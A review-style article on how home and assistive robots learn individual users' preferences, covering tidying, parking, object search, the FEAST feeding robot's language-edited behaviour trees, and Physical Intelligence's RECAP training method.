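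Ten people used both this language method and ordinary comparisons to teach a real arm to pick up a spoon hanging above a stove. They scored the language method 23.9 percent higher on average, and each answer took 11.3 percent less time even though they had to type it. Nine were satisfied with the efficiency of the language method and one with that of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for language). In another study with ten people, the robot chose which motions to ask about instead of picking them at random. Scores rose by 8.3 percent, but ratings of the motions it learned showed no statistically significant improvement.

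The language method needs preparation that a family could not do. The researchers collected 321 motions and 496 sentences for this kitchen scene alone, and the system can handle feedback only about objects included in that preparation. It also cannot yet use remarks such as "Be careful around that stove," which do not say what should change.

A robot can also learn by watching its user work. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people making pizzas while a robot arm passed them ingredients. Participants had preferences about the order of the ingredients and how many should be on the table at once. They could give explicit feedback by pressing buttons to approve or reject what the robot did. Their own actions gave implicit feedback. For example, a person who returns an ingredient to reduce clutter probably doesn't want the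 robot to bring three more.

In simulation, combining buttons with the person's actions gave the most accurate estimates of preferences. After ten pizzas, the average error was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. With 21 real people making three pizzas each, the errors were much larger, at 0.85 for the combination, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also calculated that the robot's choices would conflict with each person's preferences 33 percent of the time using actions alone, 36 percent using the combination and 47 percent using buttons alone.

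Learning from a user's actions assumes that people want the robot to follow the preferences they follow themselves. This is reasonable for the order of pizza toppings, but it fails for people who want an automated car to drive more timidly than they do.

### How people actually teach

Unlike real people, the simulated users in the pizza study pressed a button after every action and always judged it correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to train a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it rewards and punishments. The learning algorithm treated each reward as a judgement of what the robot had just done. But people also used rewards to encourage the robot towards what it should do next, and they gave more praise than criticism.

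This habit could mislead newer systems too. When a user presses the approval button, Candon and colleagues' method treats the robot's last action as better than everything else it could have done, even if the user only meant to be encouraging. This may be one reason why buttons did worse than actions with real people, though the study did not test this. People also tend to give less feedback as a collaboration goes on, so the researchers had a second, table-top robot remind participants to use the buttons.

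People also choose their feedback according to how well the robot is doing. In Mehta and Losey's study, two of the rival methods let users correct part of a motion instead of demonstrating the whole motion again. Nobody did, because after two demonstrations the robot was still too far from what they wanted for a small correction to help. A robot that accepts only corrections would therefore be frustrating to teach from scratch.

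In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people corrected a robot that was packing objects into a container. They either spoke an instruction to a computer program or talked to a remote operator, who moved the arm for them. The robot stored each correction as a position relative to other objects and reapplied it after the researchers rearranged them. The program did about as well as the operator for two of the three kinds of packing preference. People gave the program shorter and less detailed instructions, partly because the study allowed them only one, whereas they could keep talking to the operator. More participants considered the operator reliable.

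All of these studies took place in laboratories, usually in one session, with researchers nearby. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (August 2026) describes a planned test of teaching under more realistic conditions, but has no results yet. Carers with no background in robotics or computer science will teach the robot with automated help instead of advice from an expert. On their first visit to the research home, they will practise breaking a task into skills and watch videos of an expert doing the same. On the second, they will get feedback on their plans from a language model and can watch the robot repeat what it has learned, either on the real arms or in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose their own tasks to teach.

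A comparison group will skip the first visit, so the other group will have had more practice as well as more instruction. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits, but the effects of practice and instruction will still be hard to separate. They will also measure how accurately participants judge the robot's performance. If carers often think a robot has learned a task when it has not, they will stop correcting it too soon.

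## Tidying, parking and searching to suit a household

Teaching a robot takes effort, so a household should not have to teach what the robot could learn equally well from other homes. Fleet learning can give a robot data from those homes on its first day. A household's own data are worth collecting when homes differ a lot and the robot can learn what this one is like from a few examples or questions. Researchers have studied this trade-off in putting things away, choosing where to wait and finding lost objects.

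### Turning a few examples into a rule

People disagree about where shirts go, and a robot that asked about every object would be tiresome. The robot in *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) asks for a few examples instead. A large language model summarises the examples as a rule, which the robot applies to new objects.

Suppose a user types that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and black or dark purple shirts go in the closet. The model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. It then puts black and navy socks in the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt in the drawer. Without the user's examples, the same model put the socks in the drawer and the shirts in the closet, as many people would, but all four choices are wrong for this user.

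The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. When the model summarised the examples first, it put 91.2 percent of the new objects in the right place, compared with 45.6 percent when it had no examples. With examples but no summary, it scored 78.5 percent, because it often chose sensible places that didn't match the user's preferences. Summaries written by a person raised the score to 97.5 percent.

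Another method put each new object with the most similar example and scored 83.7 percent. This method fails when the user's idea of similarity is unusual. Someone who separates formal from casual clothes does not want dress trousers stored with sweatpants, even though both are trousers. The language model handles such cases better because it applies the rule set by the user's examples using general knowledge about clothes learned from other people's writing, such as that navy is a dark colour.

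These results probably exaggerate how much personal data would help in an average home. The researchers deliberately included many ways of sorting, so common sense did poorly, and a real household may have habits that don't follow any rule. In a separate survey, 40 people preferred the language model's placements in 47 percent of cases and the similarity method's in 19 percent, with no preference in the rest. But they judged how well each method followed preferences they were given, not their own.

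The real robot put away 85 percent of 240 objects correctly, taking 15 to 20 seconds for each. Its overhead cameras located 92.5 percent of the objects. Of those, it identified the right category for 95.5 percent and successfully moved 96.2 percent. Given the category, the language model always chose the right place, so the errors came from locating, categorizing and moving objects. The rule also made objects easier to recognize, because an image classifier was right 95.5 percent of the time when choosing between the rule's categories, but only 70.7 percent when choosing between the names of all the objects in the scene.

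The researchers simplified the robot's job by telling it where the drawers and boxes were. They also used a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old. The model sometimes listed the examples instead of finding a rule, or merged "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers", which lost the distinction the user cared about. A user could spot either mistake by reading the summary, which is easier than finding it in a neural network's weights.

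### Preferences stated in advance

TidyBot's users describe their preferences before the robot starts work. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues that these descriptions may not match what people want during the task. Someone may say before dinner that plates belong on the table, then decide to serve from the kitchen once the guests arrive. The robot's actions can also change what people want. Newman therefore proposes learning from what people do during the task, such as where they look, how they steer the robot and which of its mistakes they correct.

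Newman's experiments support the case for personal data more directly than they support this claim about timing. In one, people steered a robot arm in an assisted-eating task, and Newman used a model to recognise their actions from their eye movements. Newman tested the model on each person after training it on the others, and its accuracy ranged from 53 to 82 percent across 19 people. A new user could therefore learn little from an average of 69 percent about how well the model would work for them.

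In another experiment, 199 people each arranged a virtual dinner table five times, choosing from 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery. General-purpose AI models then predicted each arrangement from the same person's other tables. The predictions reproduced some habits, such as the distances between objects, but did not match people's preferences exactly. How closely a prediction matched the real table was also a poor guide to whether people would accept it. People rejected most tables on which objects had shifted noticeably at random, but accepted nearly all of those with structured shifts.

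Newman's method starts with a model trained on many people and updates a small part of it whenever the user moves a misplaced object. In simulations of putting dishes away, it initially performed about as well as a large network trained on many people, and it adapted as quickly as a simple linear model. Immediately after the simulated user's preferences suddenly changed, it did better than both, although the large network recovered sooner in the most complex setting.

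### Requests that leave out the details

A user who says "help me with the laundry" may want the robot to fetch the detergent, pick up a sock or empty the dryer. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) interprets such requests by comparing what the user does alone with what they ask the robot to do. A model that reads images and text rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, including lifting, bending, reaching overhead and remembering. A simple statistical model then uses the past week's ratings to learn which demands lead this user to ask for help.

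When a request is unclear, the system lists possible tasks and gives each a relevance score based on the situation and the user's recent activities. It multiplies this by a preference score, the estimated probability that the user would want help given the task's demands, such as lifting or bending. Suppose fetching the detergent has a relevance of 0.9 and picking up the sock 0.7. If the user lifts things without help but asks the robot to do anything that involves bending, the preference scores might be 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.63, so the robot offers to pick up the sock.

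The researchers tested this with three series of videos that ended with the same scene and the same request about laundry. In the earlier videos, the user had asked for help with reaching high, bending or heavy lifting, depending on the series. The system most often suggested taking a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer for the user who avoided reaching, picking up the sock for the one who avoided bending, and fetching the detergent for the one who avoided lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions both suited the user and helped to start the wash. Without the preference score, neither suggestion involved the kind of movement the user avoided in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials.

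The system took about a minute to make its suggestions. Reducing the underlying model's reasoning cut this to just over 20 seconds, but also reduced the number of successful trials from 29 to 25. Many people would pick up the sock faster themselves, though someone who cannot bend down might be willing to wait.

The patterns in these tests were also unusually clear. In a second test, with a robot at a university reception desk, Aliasghari and Nejat's team played the people, and user studies are still to come. In a real home, people may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, because a physiotherapist told them to or because they don't know the robot can help. In each case, the system would treat this as evidence that they prefer to do the task alone.

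### Learning whose mug it is

A robot cannot learn which mug belongs to whom from data collected in other kitchens. If a user says "put my cup back", the robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one to pick up. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot learn such facts by asking questions through smart glasses, which share the user's view during everyday activities.

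When the user handles a cup, the system considers what tasks the robot might later use it for. A language model lists the personal facts that could change what the robot should do and drops any that the robot already knows. It scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 on both relevance to what the user is doing and usefulness, and the system multiplies the two scores. If the user is drinking, the cup's usual contents might score 2 × 2 = 4 and its usual shelf 1 × 2 = 2. The robot would then ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" It stores the answer with the cup and the user who gave it, because people in the same home may have different preferences.

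In a simulated home, 18 people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects while teaching a robot about them. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, in another it asked questions after they had finished, and in a third it asked while they worked. When the robot asked nothing, people found it hardest to work out what it still needed to know. They rated the difficulty at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 2.9 when it asked afterwards and 2.7 when it asked during the task. One participant realised only when asked that the robot needed to know what a laptop was for.

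Questions during the task also reduced the need to remember what had happened, from 5.3 to 3.6, since people could answer while holding the object. The questions may have been more disruptive, but the evidence for this was weak, and overall workload hardly differed between the three rounds. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, while five preferred to answer afterwards. Some wanted to be able to postpone questions when they were busy. The robot also confirmed that it had remembered an answer without saying what the answer was, so users could not correct a misunderstanding.

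Participants had to pretend that the objects were their own, and the study did not test whether the robot could later use what it had learned to fetch the right one. It therefore shows that people will answer the robot's questions, but not yet that their answers lead to better help. Even so, a single reliable answer about who owns a mug would be more useful than any population average. To find a mug, though, a robot could reasonably rely on where mugs are usually kept and look in the kitchen first.

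### Choosing where to wait

An idle mobile robot is a trip hazard in the middle of a hallway, but on a charging dock in another room it may be too far away to be useful. *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI), describes a model that predicts good waiting spots from a map of the home. The researchers work for Amazon, and their data came from 84 employees of a technology company who had lived with its Astro robot for at least two weeks.

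Each participant marked good and bad areas on a floor plan of their own home. The researchers scored good spots 1, bad spots 0 and unmarked spots 0.5. The resulting dataset had 47,618 possible spots, 25 centimetres apart, in 728 rooms or other regions. Only 23 percent of the spots were good, and 42 percent were bad.

The model's inputs are the walls, clutter and open floor on the robot's ordinary navigation map. For each spot, a neural network looks at the surrounding square, 3.2 metres on each side, and estimates the probabilities that the spot is bad, neutral or good. Smaller squares left out useful context, and larger ones brought in distant parts of the home that made the predictions worse. The score is

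score = 0 × P(bad) + ½ × P(neutral) + 1 × P(good)

so probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65. The researchers trained the network both to score individual spots accurately and to choose the best one in each room, since a robot needs only one place to wait.

The researchers compared the new model with choosing spots at random and with an earlier method by two of them, Glas and Smart, which avoids likely walking paths. The new model's scores were closer to users' ratings than the earlier method's, by about half a standard deviation. Its lead was smaller, about a fifth of a standard deviation, when it had to pick the best spot in each room. The spots it picked had an average user rating of 0.565. The highest possible average was about 0.65, because some rooms had no spot that users considered good. The new model and the earlier method did equally well at predicting which rooms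 had an acceptable spot.

Both methods picked spots far better than chance, the new model by 1.08 standard deviations and the earlier geometric rule by 0.99. Most of the improvement over chance was therefore possible without using anyone's preferences. The pooled ratings mainly helped in places where the robot would fit but people still did not want it, such as wide hallways, openings between rooms and small dead ends like bathrooms. Adding doors, stairs, appliances and cabinets to the map raised the average rating of the chosen spots only to 0.583. That increase could have been due to chance, though the researchers had these details for just 46 homes.

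This model pools many users' preferences to predict what people in a new home will want. It does not adapt to its owner, so two homes with the same layout get the same answer. The participants' preferences differed. One said the robot should always park near a wall, while another preferred to see it and didn't mind if it stood in the middle of the room. Bryant and colleagues could not tell how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from features of the homes that the maps left out.

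The score also doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of all users would call a spot good and half would call it bad, its score is 0.5, the same as for a spot that nobody minds. The network's three probabilities do distinguish these cases, so a robot could follow the pooled model in the hallway, where most people agree, and ask the household about spots where the probabilities of good and bad are both high. The researchers leave adapting to individual households to future work, but their participants have shown that people can mark their preferences on a map.

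### Searching for lost objects

A robot looking for a toothbrush can start in the bathroom in almost any home, but a phone could be anywhere. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this difference to decide how much a robot should rely on a personal estimate of an object's location. They asked 200 people to rate 15 objects by how fixed their places were, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged 4.3 or more, while phones, water bottles and notebooks averaged 3.8 or less. Mugs, keys and wallets were among the objects in between.

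The robot has two estimates of the probability that the object is in each room. One is based on where the object usually is across the whole population, and the other on the particular resident. The policy mixes them:

P(room) = α × P_personal(room) + (1 − α) × P_population(room)

The weight α depends on the object's average rating ρ:

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to the range from 0 to 1

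The robot therefore uses only the population estimate to choose a room for a toothbrush and only the personal estimate for a phone.

Suppose a mug has a rating of 4.1, so α is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The population estimate is 0.7 for the kitchen, 0.1 for the bedroom and 0.2 for the living room. The resident often drinks tea in bed, so the personal estimate is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mixed probabilities are

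kitchen: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54

bedroom: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

living room: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16

The robot looks in the kitchen first. For a water bottle with the same two estimates, α would be 1 and the robot would start in the bedroom.

Once in the right room, the robot looks near five objects that it expects to be close to the missing one. The researchers scored each search as the number of rooms visited plus half a point for each of the five objects that was not nearby, so lower scores are better. A robot that finds the right room on its second try, with two of the five objects nearby, scores 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The table shows how much each policy reduced the average score in simulated homes, compared with using the population estimate alone.

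| Object's usual place | Personal estimate only | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| In between | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Variable | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| All objects | 7.3% | 7.8% |

Personal estimates helped most with objects that move around, as the researchers expected. But mixing added little, since using the personal estimate for everything achieved almost the same reduction. For fixed objects, the mixed policy visits rooms in the same order as the population policy, so its 3.7 percent gain must come from better guesses about what is nearby.

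The "personal" estimate also contains no information about where the resident has left things before. It comes from a short questionnaire on five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and extraversion, so the robot is still using a kind of population data, an average for people with similar personalities. This could be useful on the first day in a new home, but a robot that had found the phone by the bed on 18 of the last 20 evenings would gain little from the questionnaire.

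The simulation probably also favours the personality estimate. Following real people's objects for weeks would have been intrusive, so Li and colleagues trained a language model on the 200 participants' answers and had it generate two weeks of object movements for 16 personality profiles in five virtual homes. They gave the language model the personality traits when it generated the movements, then tested whether knowing those traits helped to predict them. People rated the movements as fairly plausible (3.85 out of 5), but this does not establish that personality affects how people move objects in real homes as strongly as it did in the virtual ones.

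The researchers also asked participants to choose between the two kinds of prediction without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, participants chose the personality-based prediction 28 percent of the time for fixed objects and 36 percent for variable ones. The increase supports personalising more for objects that move around. But participants still chose the population prediction nearly two thirds of the time for variable objects, and the policy does not use that prediction when choosing a room for them.

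A home robot could apply the same formula to better data, its own history of where it has seen each object. The study of changing routines described earlier found that a raw history of this kind helped the robot find things. The history could replace both the personality estimate and the average rating of how fixed an object's place is, since some families keep their keys on a hook and others keep their toothbrushes in a travel bag. The robot would start with the population estimate for every object, then give more weight to its own sightings as they accumulated.

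## A feeding robot that its users can change by asking

A feeding robot's mistakes are more serious than those of a robot that looks for a mug in the wrong room, because a misplaced fork can hurt someone. People who need help eating also want very different things from a robot. One told researchers at Cornell University that it should move as fast as possible until it was near the user's head. Another said, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly," referring to a breathing tube in the neck.

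*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm whose users can change its behavior by speaking or typing a request. The arm sits on a wheelchair or a stand and can pick up a fork, a mug with a straw or a soft mouth wiper. A language model interprets each request, but it can propose only the kinds of edit that the researchers chose in advance. To find out what people would ask for, the team interviewed 21 care recipients with conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. The interviews produced 46 types of request, and the finished system can handle 36 of them. It cannot keep food warm, follow a user's gaze or learn preferences over time.

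### From a request to a new behaviour

FEAST stores each skill as a behaviour tree, a branching plan that controls which step the robot takes next. As the textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) explains, the ends of the branches are actions, such as moving the fork, or conditions, such as whether the user's mouth is open. A signal travels down from the root, and each step that receives it reports that it is running, has succeeded or has failed. At the branching points, these reports determine where the signal goes next. A "sequence" runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" tries them in order until one works.

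A simplified sequence for giving a bite might be to wait for an open mouth, move the fork to the mouth, wait until the user has taken the food, and move back a little. Aimee Whitneck, a co-author of the paper who has multiple sclerosis, used the robot at dinner with another person, who sat across from it. The arm got in the way, so Whitneck asked the robot to "move to retract position after every bite."

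The system sent this request and the behaviour trees to GPT-4o, a language model that is now several generations old. Every step and setting in the trees has a readable name, and the model had to reply with a structured edit, which in this case added a "retract" step after the bite. An ordinary program then checked that the edit had the right form and used names that exist. When an edit fails this check, the program sends it back to the model with the error, up to three times. A second check compared the edit with the safety rules before the system changed the tree. Finally, GPT-4o wrote a short summary for the user, reporting that the robot would now retract after using the fork but that the system could not add the step for drinks or wipes.

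*CommandSwarm* (2026) uses language models to control groups of robots. It gives the main reason for using behaviour trees, which is that a program can inspect the model's output and reject any action that is not allowed. Nobody can check a retrained neural network this way, because its weights do not list the actions it will take.

### What users can and cannot change

The researchers gave every setting a range of permitted values and allowed users to add only three kinds of step. The table shows some of the limits.

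| Change | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Low, medium or high | Anything faster |
| Wait before the robot picks up food unprompted | 5 to 100 seconds | Shorter or longer waits |
| Asking the user to confirm | On or off | Any other value |
| Distance from the face | Down to a fixed minimum | Anything closer, such as a wiper at 3 cm |
| New steps | Pause, wait for a gesture, or retract from a tested position | All other steps, and retracting from an untested position |

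Users can also change how deep the robot dips food in sauce, the angle at which it skewers food, whether it speaks, and whether a button, a gesture or a sensor ends a sip.

The refusal at 3 cm came while an occupational therapist was testing the system. The therapist then asked how close the wiper could come, and the system accepted a request to bring it as close as possible, up to the limit. Users cannot change FEAST's limit by asking, whereas Baxter's users could have taught it to carry a knife closer to people.

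Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the first choice may be wrong. At one meal, Whitneck asked for everything to come as close as possible, and the system set the distance to 7 cm. This was still too far, so the experimenters lowered the minimum to 6 cm. A family without an engineer would have had a safe robot that could not feed its user. Some limits also have little to do with safety. During the social dinner, Whitneck set the countdown to the next bite to 100 seconds. This was too short to keep up with the conversation, and Whitneck wanted a much longer countdown next time. The published range for the similar timer in the table ends at 100.

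The researchers describe checks on individual edits but none on combinations. In another of the therapist's tests, the robot agreed to bring food without waiting for an open mouth. A user could combine this with the highest speed, the shortest distance and no confirmation screens. Each of these is allowed, but together they give someone who starts to cough less time to react. The user would then depend on protections that users cannot change by asking, including an emergency stop button and a fork holder that snaps under excessive force.

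### Gestures that users define

By default, the robot brings food when the user opens their mouth, which can cause trouble in conversation. Benjamin Howe, the other home user and also an author, has a spinal cord injury and very limited head and neck movement. For a social meal, he created his own signal of keeping his mouth open for five seconds.

To add a gesture, the user gives it a name and a description, such as "shaking my head from right to left". They record three to five examples of the gesture and three to five of other movements. GPT-4o writes a small program that detects the gesture from the position of the head and points on the face. The system tests the program on the recordings, reports any errors to the model up to three times, and keeps the best version. The model can leave some numbers unset, such as how far the head must turn to count as a shake. The system tries ten values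 for each and keeps those that classify the recordings best. The user can test the result while the robot isn't holding a utensil, then ask for the gesture to be added to a behaviour tree.

The researchers tested this on eight gestures with three people who had no mobility limitations but wore restraint bands to simulate them. The detectors scored 0.90 with personalised settings and 0.63 without, where 1 means no missed gestures and no false alarms. These scores appear to come from the same recordings that the system used to build the detectors, so the detectors would probably do worse on new movements. Both gestures Howe created at home were detected with 83 percent accuracy.

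The language model has more freedom with gestures than with any other edit, because it writes new code to detect them instead of choosing a value from a range. A faulty detector could make the robot bring food before the user is ready. However, the detector only outputs whether it has detected the gesture, so it cannot make the arm move faster or come closer than the settings allow.

### Six meals in two homes

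In January 2025, the team spent five days testing the robot in Whitneck's and Howe's homes. After a practice meal, each had one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with a researcher for company. The menu included chicken nuggets, strawberries with whipped cream and, for one of Howe's lunches, just his usual protein shake. The robot succeeded in picking up food 89 percent of the time on average and in delivering it 93 percent of the time.

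On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Whitneck averaged 22 and Howe 7, compared with a typical score of 37 for other tasks. Both felt more independent and more in control of their meals than with their professional caregivers. Howe also found it easier to tell the robot what he wanted.

The experimenters intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions. They attributed eight interventions to the web page, seven to hardware, two to the robot's skills and one to personalisation. This count understates the personalisation system's problems, because they classed lowering the 7 cm limit as a skill problem. In the most alarming failure, the arm fell after giving Howe a drink, possibly because of low voltage, which checking edits to the behaviour tree cannot prevent. The researchers also list a fall that ended another of his meals, one that is not among the six.

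The safety checks also could not detect when the language model had misinterpreted a request. Whitneck wanted to press a button after a sip or a wipe, but have the robot sense when a bite was finished. Getting these settings took five requests and two questions. The first request mentioned only sips but changed the setting for all three tools. Every wrong edit passed the checks because it was safe. Howe's request to stop showing confirmation pages apparently lost its first letter and reached the system as "top show", and the robot turned the pages on. The opposite mistake could remove a confirmation that the user wanted.

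The summaries gave users a chance to notice such mistakes, but a language model wrote them too, so they could also be wrong. When Howe asked the robot to treat a wipe as finished once he held still, the system would, according to the summary, "keep the user's head still". The robot could not do this, but a new user might well have reached for the emergency stop. An ordinary program could avoid this kind of error by displaying the old and new values of each setting.

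### The therapist's comparison

The occupational therapist, who had not worked on the project, read the manual and had a practice meal, then invented ten scenarios and adapted the robot to each. The therapist used 13 requests and two questions, and the experimenters intervened twice. The therapist rated the results 5 out of 5 for meeting the scenarios' needs and 4.6 for ease, and preferred the personalised robot to the default one in all ten.

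That preference is weak evidence, because each scenario described someone the default did not suit, such as a person who wanted less ketchup. It would be more informative to give both versions to care recipients new to the robot and see which they use. The test does show that a professional from outside the project could make the changes with little help.

### The case for working with one or two people

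Whitneck and Howe had been working with the researchers since November 2022, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have reduced Whitneck and Howe's workload. The two were also co-authors, so they had an interest in the robot's success. Five days is too short to show whether people keep adjusting a robot after the first week, or whether the robot can adapt as an illness changes what they can do.

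The researchers defend working closely with one or two people as an established method in assistive technology. They cite feedback from Whitneck and Howe, which led them to have the robot hold the fork at a right angle to its arm, as a person's wrist would, so that it blocked less of the user's view. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Washington, argue more broadly that people with disabilities and academics should share power over the research, because each group has expertise the other lacks. Their first partner, Tyler Schrenk, helped them list what can go wrong at a meal, from a coughing fit to an unintended click. He observed that users could solve many of these problems themselves if the robot let them retry a movement or take over.

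An outsider might never have compiled that list. But a robot that suits its co-designers may not suit others. When five other people and Schrenk's friend Jonathan Ko each used the Washington robot to eat a meal on campus, the robot's usability grades ranged from F to A+.

### Choosing from a menu instead

Ko, a co-author who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He changed its behaviour through a settings menu instead of by asking. The menu let him adjust three of the arm's positions, its distance from his mouth, its speed near his face and whether it continued without his input. He could try each movement straight after changing it. "This was the sweet spot," he said. "I don't want to have to type in code." But he wanted the robot to work out the layout of obstacles around him by itself.

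The menu let Ko change the arm's resting position himself, while FEAST's users have to ask an experimenter to change such positions. In some lighting, the robot could not detect his face reliably, so he steered the arm to his mouth manually, which took many separate movements. He then found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he could do the whole movement with one button press. By the Cornell team's own count, the Washington system handles only 17 of the 46 types of request, but the list comes from the interviews that guided FEAST's design, which gives FEAST an advantage.

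The Washington robot still needed a lot of help from Ko. It delivered at least 80 percent of bites by itself at six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80 percent of bites by itself at five. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver is on standby. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because he types by dictation and cannot dictate while chewing.

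With language, users do not have to find the right setting or know what it is called. A single request to go as fast as possible can change the speed of several skills, and someone who cannot easily use a touchscreen can say it aloud. In *VoicePilot* (2024), 11 older adults without disabilities used speech to control Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and mostly felt in control. But *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) notes that the system was slow to respond and sometimes did unintended things when a command was ambiguous.

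A menu shows users which changes are possible and which option they have chosen. FEAST accepts any sentence, but it too can make only certain changes, and its users had to find out which ones by asking. A robot could combine the two methods by taking the request in words and then showing the affected settings on a menu for the user to confirm or correct.

### Eating in company

Kashyap and colleagues asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating at a restaurant with a robot's help, using an image generator to illustrate the scenes. The study didn't test a robot, so it shows what people expect to want. Participants wanted to give commands in many ways, including buttons, speech and eye movements, but wanted the robot to communicate very little. A beep or a light would be enough, ideally before the arm moved. One participant suggested a red, yellow and green light, "so I know what it's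 about to do."

The home trial supports this. Whitneck and Howe both turned off the robot's voice when they were with other people. Howe also turned it off while watching television. During that meal, he could not see his tablet when the wiper was at his mouth, so he could not check what the robot was waiting for. He suggested adding a small display to the gripper.

Timing also matters more in company, as Whitneck found when watching the countdown. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to detect cues such as chewing, talking and head movements, and estimates from them when someone is ready for a bite. It learned these cues from 14 people without motor impairments, and each user sets a single threshold for how assertive the robot should be. This is another compromise between population data and personal preference. People whose conditions affect how they chew or move their heads may need more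 adjustment than one threshold allows.

The participants in the restaurant study wanted control over the robot, but they also wanted it to learn. One proposed a "teaching mode" for showing it things such as how small to cut food. They preferred that it respond to what it could observe or what they chose to tell it, rather than infer their diagnoses. FEAST partly meets this wish, since a user can ask it to slow down without explaining why. But it does not learn from past requests, and experimenters had to load earlier settings for each new situation. Whitneck suggested that users could describe where they were eating and have the robot propose settings to start from. The robot could check these proposals as it checks spoken requests, so that it would not bring the fork closer than the limit even if it guessed wrong about the user's habits.

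## How Physical Intelligence and 1X improve robots already in use

When Whitneck asked the feeding robot to move back after every bite, FEAST edited a plan and left the robot's neural networks unchanged. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for other firms' robots, instead retrains the network that moves the arms. The person whose laundry the robot folds doesn't have to give any feedback. It comes from annotators, who mark each attempt at a task as a success or a failure, and from remote operators, who take over when the robot goes wrong.

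### How RECAP learns from one folded shirt

Physical Intelligence calls its method RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2026). It starts with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. Demonstrations are not enough, as the company's plain-language account of the method, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains. A robot that only copies people will sometimes make a small mistake, such as a slightly misplaced grip, and end up in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. RECAP therefore also trains the model on the robot's own attempts, including the bad ones.

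The robot in these experiments is a pair of arms fixed in place, with three cameras. In the first version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) gave the robot 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten and fold it, and stack it in the corner of a table.

Suppose the robot pulls a T-shirt flat, fumbles with a sleeve and has almost finished folding when its left arm swings up and crumples the shirt. The researchers recorded a robot making this mistake, but that robot recovered by itself. In this example, an expert operator takes over and spreads the shirt out again. The robot then folds and stacks it, finishing after 170 seconds. An annotator checks the fold and the shirt's position on the table and marks the attempt a success.

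The program turns that single mark into a reward for every step:

reward = −1 for each step before the end

reward = 0 at the end, if the attempt succeeded

reward = −C at the end, if it failed, where C is a large number

In a successful attempt, the rewards still to come from any moment add up to minus the number of steps left. RECAP trains a second neural network, the value function, to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Suppose each step lasts a second. Just before the arm swung up, the value function might have predicted −50, or 50 seconds to go. This attempt took another 110 seconds, but most nearly folded shirts do not get crumpled. The penalty C also lowers the prediction when the robot is likely to fail.

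The next step is to work out which actions went better or worse than expected. The measure is called the advantage:

advantage = rewards during the action + value after it − value before it

An action's advantage is the reduction in the predicted time left minus the time the action took, as long as the robot is on course to succeed. If an action takes 20 seconds and reduces the predicted time left by 30 seconds, its advantage is 10. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold, which depends on the task and is 0 in this example.

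| Time (seconds) | What happens | Predicted seconds left | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Robot pulls the shirt flat | 120 → 90 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Positive |
| 20–40 | Robot fumbles with a sleeve | 90 → 80 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Negative |
| 40–60 | Robot folds in the sides | 80 → 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Positive |
| 60–80 | Left arm crumples the shirt | 50 → 100 | −50 − 20 = −70 | Negative |
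| 80–100 | Expert spreads the shirt out | 100 → 80 | 20 − 20 = 0 | Positive |
| 100–170 | Robot folds and stacks the shirt | 80 → 0 | 80 − 70 = 10 | Positive |

The value function can also trace a failure to an earlier mistake. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and then struggles to insert it. A good value function predicts trouble as soon as the robot has the wrong grip, so the grip gets the negative label.

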